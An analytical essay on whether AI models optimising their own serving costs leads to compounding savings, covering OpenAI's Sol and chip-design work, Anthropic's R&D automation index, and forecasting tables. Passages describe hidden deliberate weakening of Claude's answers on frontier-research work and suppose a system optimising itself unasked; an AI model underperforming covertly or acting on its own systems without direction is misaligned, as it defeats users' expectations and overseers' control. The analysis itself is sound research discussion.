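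OpenAI wrote in its post of 29 July that Sol had rewritten production kernels "autonomously". OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published the next day, described the same work as taking place "within a human-led process".

These descriptions are compatible. The second post also uses the word "autonomously", so the most natural reading is that people ran the project and Sol carried out long stretches of it without step-by-step instructions. But someone who read only the first post could easily conclude that Sol had started the project.

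QbitAI interprets the first post in much the same way in its Chinese news article *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了* (2026), writing that people still decided the goals, which tools Sol could use, how to measure success and whether new code went into production.

OpenAI also described the 20% saving slightly more cautiously in its second post. It first wrote that Sol's kernel work "reduced" the cost of serving by that amount, and later that the work "helped reduce" it, which allows for contributions from engineers or other changes. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* (September 2026) quotes the company as saying that Sol "helped improve" the serving software and that people still set research priorities and judge the results.

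### What OpenAI's percentages can and cannot show

All these figures come from the company that sells the models. Neither of the July posts gives the original cost, the period of measurement or the range of results across workloads. Google's account of Borg is more convincing because it explains how engineers tested the new rule on unseen data and then measured it in production.

It is also wrong to multiply OpenAI's percentages together. A 20% cost reduction followed by 15% more tokens from the same hardware would leave 0.8/1.15, or about 70%, of the original cost, but only if the two gains are separate and both apply to the whole cost. OpenAI describes the 20% as an end-to-end figure, so it may already include some benefit from the new draft model. Speculative decoding also speeds up only output generation, not prompt processing. If generation accounted for 60% of the cost, a 15% gain there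 would save about 8% of the total, not 13%.

We also cannot add the gain of over 20% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 to Sol's 20%, because the GPT-5.5 figure is an increase in speed, Sol's is a reduction in cost, and the two have different starting points.

Prices are even less informative. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens. It cut Terra's price by 20% and left Sol's standard price unchanged. Passing on a 20% saving in serving costs would have lowered Luna's price only to $0.80. The rest of the cut must have come from other savings, a lower profit margin or both, and OpenAI credits "years of improvements" in how it builds and serves its models.

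If prices did measure Sol's contribution, its own price should have fallen too, since it was Sol's serving software that Sol had worked on.

Savings of this size also don't require a model to lead the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* describes a larger saving from June 2026, based on an anonymous source quoted by The Information. OpenAI engineers reportedly told colleagues that they had cut inference costs by more than half, and applied the changes to visitors without an account. Nobody has revealed the method, and the engineers may well have used coding agents. But the report gives some idea of how much room for savings remained shortly before OpenAI described Sol's work. To know what Sol added, a forecaster would have to estimate what the engineers could have saved in the same time without it.

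### Later cases

In October 2026 OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a mode in which GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to eight times as fast as in its standard mode. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), an OpenAI executive says the company used its internal models to optimise serving on Nvidia's chips. Neither company says how much of the speedup came from the models' work, and Nvidia has an interest in promoting its hardware.

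A faster system also isn't necessarily more efficient. A GPU can generate each user's response sooner if it serves fewer users at once, but each fetch of the model's weights from memory then serves fewer users. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and costs twice as much. Ultrafast might likewise need more hardware per token, even if Astra's kernels are excellent.

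Together AI, a company that serves open models, reports in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* that its AI agents rewrote and combined the kernels of Llama 3.2 1B. The model then produced 2,118 tokens per second, compared with 1,649 for hand-written code, a gain of 28%. Llama 3.2 1B is far too small to have done this work itself, so the example shows one AI system improving the efficiency of another. The result also comes from a single small model. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* presents such agents as a way to keep production systems tuned as models, traffic and chips change.

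OpenAI has also used its models to help design its first custom chip, Jalapeño, which runs trained models. Engineers began using o3-mini for this work in early 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. Engineers confirmed that the changes worked on the finished chip.

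Amdahl's argument applies to area as well as time. If those two units together filled half the chip, the whole chip would shrink by only 5% to 6.5%. A smaller chip is cheaper to make, but the cost of serving a model doesn't fall by the same percentage. Mint's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño chip claims major AI speed boost* reports OpenAI's claim that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems. Most of that gain could come from its overall design, including how it moves data between chips, rather than from the circuits the models improved.

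In the same November account, OpenAI reports that its models improved the power, performance and area of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%. The models used commercial chip-design software to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved correctly. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. It sells its chips widely, so competitors' models will presumably benefit as much as OpenAI's.

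OpenAI also tested successive models on two small open-source processors. Each model had to make a processor carry out more instructions per second, and a design scored zero if it failed a correctness check. When the models used about the same number of tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the general tendency for newer models to optimise better.

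All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI warns that this may be partly because the models could omit features, such as extra instructions, that did little for speed in the tests. A processor without those features might be faster, but it wouldn't do all the same work, so some of the gain wouldn't count as efficiency.

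### Who grants access

In each of these cases, people gave the system access that an ordinary deployed model doesn't have. Google's engineers marked the code that AlphaEvolve could edit. OpenAI let its models analyse production traffic, run experiments on its GPUs and rewrite code in its serving software. OpenAI and AMD let models work on confidential chip designs.

Companies may also restrict access as models become more capable. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model to reach that threshold, and that OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

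Anthropic has gone further and limited the help its customers can get from Claude. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the document that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June. Citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", the company said it would make Claude less effective at some work on developing frontier language models, such as building systems for initial training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

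At first, users wouldn't have known when the limits applied. Fable 5 would still have answered, but Anthropic could have altered the prompt, shifted the model's internal activity or added a small set of weights to make the answer less useful. Someone trying to speed up a training system might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, when Anthropic had weakened its answers. Such hidden limits would also make it harder for outside researchers to measure how well a model optimises.

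The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He thought this would let the leading laboratory keep advancing while others fell behind. If the aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, he argued, the leading laboratory should be the one to stop using its model this way.

Within days, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026) and promised to make the limits visible. According to Fortune (2026), flagged requests would now go openly to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and customers who connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction, so an outside laboratory that requests Fable 5 still can't rely on its full ability for this work.

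## Do the gains compound, and what should a forecaster assume?

If a model cuts its own serving cost by 20%, a long-range forecast still depends on whether that saving makes the next one easier or harder to find. A costly system could become cheap within months if savings get easier to find, but the cost will soon level off if each saving uses up some of the easy options. Writers have argued about this for more than a decade, and some detailed figures became available in 2026.

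### Why one saving need not lead to the next

Suppose the first round of optimisation cuts the cost of a task by 20%. The table gives the remaining cost, as a share of the original, under three assumptions about later rounds.

| Rounds completed | Every cut is 20% | The cut in round n is 20%/n | Each cut is half the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 67% | 68% |
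| 10 | 11% | 54% | 65% |
| 100 | almost nothing | 34% | 65% |

If each cut is half the one before, the cost never falls below about 65% of its starting level. If the cuts shrink more slowly, as in the middle column, enough rounds can bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster therefore can't infer from diminishing returns alone whether the cost will level off above zero. The two shrinking patterns are also identical for the first two rounds and hard to tell apart after three.

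Cutting the cost of tokens can make further cuts cheaper to find. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on tokens to find a way to cut their cost by 20%. The same money then buys 25% more searching. Finding a second 20% cut would cost $880,000 if it took 10% more searching than the first, but $1.2 million if it took 50% more. If tokens make up only half of the search budget, with the rest going on engineers and experiments, the same money buys 11% more searching after the first cut.

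A saving could also make the system better at finding further savings, but a faster kernel doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls the missing effect "recursive gain". A system achieves it if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. The paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue across a sequence of systems.

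It also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even though each improvement takes more work. If the next saving takes twice as much work but four times as many agents split that work efficiently, the saving arrives in half the time. A forecaster therefore needs to assume how long each improvement will take as well as how much it will save.

### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on returns

Yudkowsky made the case for continued returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the key quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking power a system gains when it uses its existing power to improve its hardware or algorithms. Some of his evidence is from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and successive advances did not take longer and longer. Yudkowsky infers that better minds did not become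 much harder to find over that range.

This is evidence about capability more than efficiency. Larger brains also use more energy, so evolution was not producing the same mind with less of it.

Thorstad (2024) makes the case against compounding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that defenders of rapid self-improvement haven't supported their assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the productivity of the research behind Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, adds that even a slow decline becomes substantial over many cycles. If research productivity falls by 10% per cycle, only 12% is left after twenty cycles.

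The two sides can accept the same chip data and still disagree. At one doubling every two years, the 18-fold fall means each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. Yudkowsky replies that the researchers' brains ran at the same speed throughout. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling would have made them twice as fast, so the next one would have taken 43% less time despite needing 14% more thought.

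A sceptic can answer that chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up by the same amount. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of chip research is thinking.

If thinking were the only input, the chip figures would support Yudkowsky's view even for modest savings. At the same rate of decline, each 20% cut in cost would take about 4% more work than the last, while letting the same budget buy 25% more work. But serving software may have room for only a few doublings, whereas chips had room for more than twenty.

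Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have since adopted a weaker version. A draft paper, *rebooting the singularity*, answers recent philosophical critics by defending the idea of "a period of rapid technological progress" once AI can contribute to AI research. This is easier to defend than the version Thorstad criticises, in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, because a period of rapid progress can end.

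*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which automation could offset diminishing returns. Progress in one field of research can make other fields more productive, and higher output can pay for more research. The second applies to efficiency even if a saving doesn't make the model more capable, because the developer can spend the money saved on chips.

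### Lambert's friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position between the two in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He accepts that self-improvement is real and that coding assistants make the problems of training larger models easier to tackle. But he argues that this does not lead to a "fast takeoff", a sudden rise to far greater capability, because friction in the research process reduces what each improvement adds to the next. He compares this friction to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get.

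A reader commenting on Interconnects asks whether the friction Lambert describes is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Anthropic's experience suggests that some of it is temporary. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change as well. It estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would relieve reviewers of some work, but the other two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. Anthropic also has more new ideas and tools than its staff can pursue, so relieving one bottleneck may expose another. The friction is therefore a good reason to expect delays, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent limit.

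### A model of the feedback loop

Nine researchers, most of them economists, have tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. Their main loop has three steps:

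1. A more capable model adds to the total research effort.
2. More research effort produces better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given capability.
3. Better algorithms give the next model more capability for the same amount of training compute.

The loop sustains an acceleration if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability, and c converts better algorithms back into points. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

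Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.6 ECI points. Then e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured e directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had raised their output about fourfold by spring 2026, while its benefit had been unclear in early 2025. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the time of the calculation. A fourfold increase in output over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the feedback is getting stronger.

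Feedback below the threshold can still more than double the effect of an outside push, such as a larger training run. At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 further points, those lead to another 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4. But the effect of each push fades, so progress slows without further pushes.

The conclusion is sensitive to the figures used. The same paper also cites an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that overall algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. Two of its authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

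Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose half of a system's cost comes from kernels and half from something AI can't improve. If AI halves the kernel cost in each round, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and about 56. The cuts shrink from 25% to 17% to 10%, even though the AI is as good at improving kernels as before. Some components also have limited room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

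The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are for serving software. The first large savings in serving costs may therefore come from components that leave little room for further savings.

A cut in serving costs also helps research less than its size suggests. In the model, it lets a laboratory run more AI researchers for the same money, so the benefit depends on how much of the research budget goes on running them. A 20% cut raises total research effort by about 2% if that share is 10%, and by about 12% if it is 50%. Laboratories don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

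### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic has published the most data on how much of its own development work is done by AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code are an especially poor measure of efficiency work, because a good optimisation may delete code.

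The fourfold gain behind the 9% estimate comes from a poll of 130 employees in March 2026, and such answers are hard to interpret. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

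The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the code figures show much less than Anthropic implies. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he describes the evidence as "just faster coding", entirely under human control, and argues that general intelligence will require new ideas. Anthropic answers that such ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Marcus is right that people were still in control, but Anthropic has the better argument about running costs, since many small fixes can halve a bill without any new idea.

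In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

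According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was grading its own contribution, so an independent check would make the figures more convincing.

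A share of work also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest. An AL4 task still starts with a person's instruction, so the index doesn't measure whether Claude would look for savings unasked.

### Is progress actually faster?

Early in 2026, the evidence from capability trends was thin. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought Anthropic might have started an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. He noted that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. In September the technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on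 real research tasks as flat. Around the same time, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

A newer estimate is higher. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October, and published its findings on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, capabilities had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers this share very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7. That is close to a doubling but short of one, so the estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's earlier finding.

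There are several reasons for caution. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises a separate analysis from Anthropic.

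A doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that returns half a point for every point gained eventually doubles the rate of progress and then holds it there. METR's estimate would fit both a loop of that strength and the early stages of a stronger one. A further rise in pace would indicate the stronger loop if research staff and computing were growing no faster than before.

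METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, and that progress did not yet depend on AI working fully autonomously. METR measured how fast models became more capable but did not measure how fast they became cheaper to run.

### The price trend as a baseline

The first generally capable system may be too expensive for most uses. Suppose using it costs $1,000 for work that a professional does in a day for $400. A forecaster who wants to know when it will replace or assist many professionals has to estimate how quickly that price will fall, and who or what will bring it down.

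The price of a general AI system would probably fall quickly even without self-optimisation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Much of this fall can happen without any change to the original system, for example when a smaller new model reaches the same score or when competition reduces profit margins. A fivefold fall in a general system's first year would be in line with this trend, and a forecaster should credit self-optimisation only with a fall beyond it.

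This rule can mislead in both directions. The trend already includes some work by AI, such as the scheduling method that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. And if people are running out of ideas for savings, AI may be keeping prices falling at the usual rate, in which case the rule would leave out its contribution. A laboratory could get a better answer by giving two similar teams the same serving software and budget, and letting only one use the new model.

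Recent prices don't clearly depart from the trend. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors from November 2026, cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that average AI prices fell by just over 21% in six weeks. At that rate, prices would fall nearly eightfold in a year, which is within the 5- to 10-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found. If the pace of price cuts had doubled, the yearly fall would have been 25- to 100-fold. But six weeks is a short period, the data cover only Ramp's customers, and the article doesn't say whether the figure compares models of equal capability.

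### Three forecasts for the same system

The table starts from the $1,000 system and assumes that its price would fall fivefold a year anyway. It then adds savings from self-optimisation, assuming that the developer passes them on to customers.

| Assumption about self-optimisation | Savings beyond the trend | Price after one year | Time until the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | $200 | 17 months |
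| Likely under direction | First 20%, then half as much in each round, for a total of 35% | $130 | 14 months |
| Automatic | 20% every month, without a floor | $14 | 6 months |

With directed self-optimisation, the price reaches $100 only about three months sooner. Uncertainty in the price trend matters more, because a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to that level in 12 months without any self-optimisation. A forecaster should probably study the trend first.

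The automatic forecast differs so much mostly because it assumes that savings never shrink. If a system started optimising itself unasked and each cut was half the one before, the price after a year would still be about $130. Acting unasked could bring the savings forward by a few weeks or months and would raise questions of control, but it would not by itself make the savings compound. A forecaster who assumes both unprompted optimisation and compounding savings should justify each separately.

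The difference is just as large for the number of copies a developer can run. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. With the same chips, a total saving of 35% would allow about 46,000, while a 20% saving every month for a year would allow about 437,000. Forecasts of very fast research often depend on numbers like the larger one.

"Likely under direction" is the best default on the present evidence, but using it requires forecasting what people will do. The savings come only after a developer gives the model access to its serving software, sets up reliable tests and approves the changes. If there is an 80% chance that this happens within the year, the expected price in the example is $144. A competitor that uses the same model through an ordinary subscription may get none of the savings in its own systems. Anthropic similarly thinks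 that AI will most likely do much of the development while people set the direction and judge the results.

The savings may also come in bursts. A new model or chip often needs new kernels and settings, which creates new room to optimise. A model might then save 35% on each generation of serving software, without the savings on one generation carrying over fully to the next. A forecaster who multiplied these savings together would greatly overestimate how fast costs fall.

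The automatic forecast deserves some weight. In August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. These estimates predate the evidence from 2026, which on balance points to stronger feedback. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

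Companies could greatly improve these forecasts by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. For running costs, the most useful addition would be a record of successive savings on the same serving software, with the same engineers and chips, to show whether the savings shrink. Three successive cuts of 20% would leave 51% of the original cost, while cuts of 20%, 10% and 5% would leave 68%.
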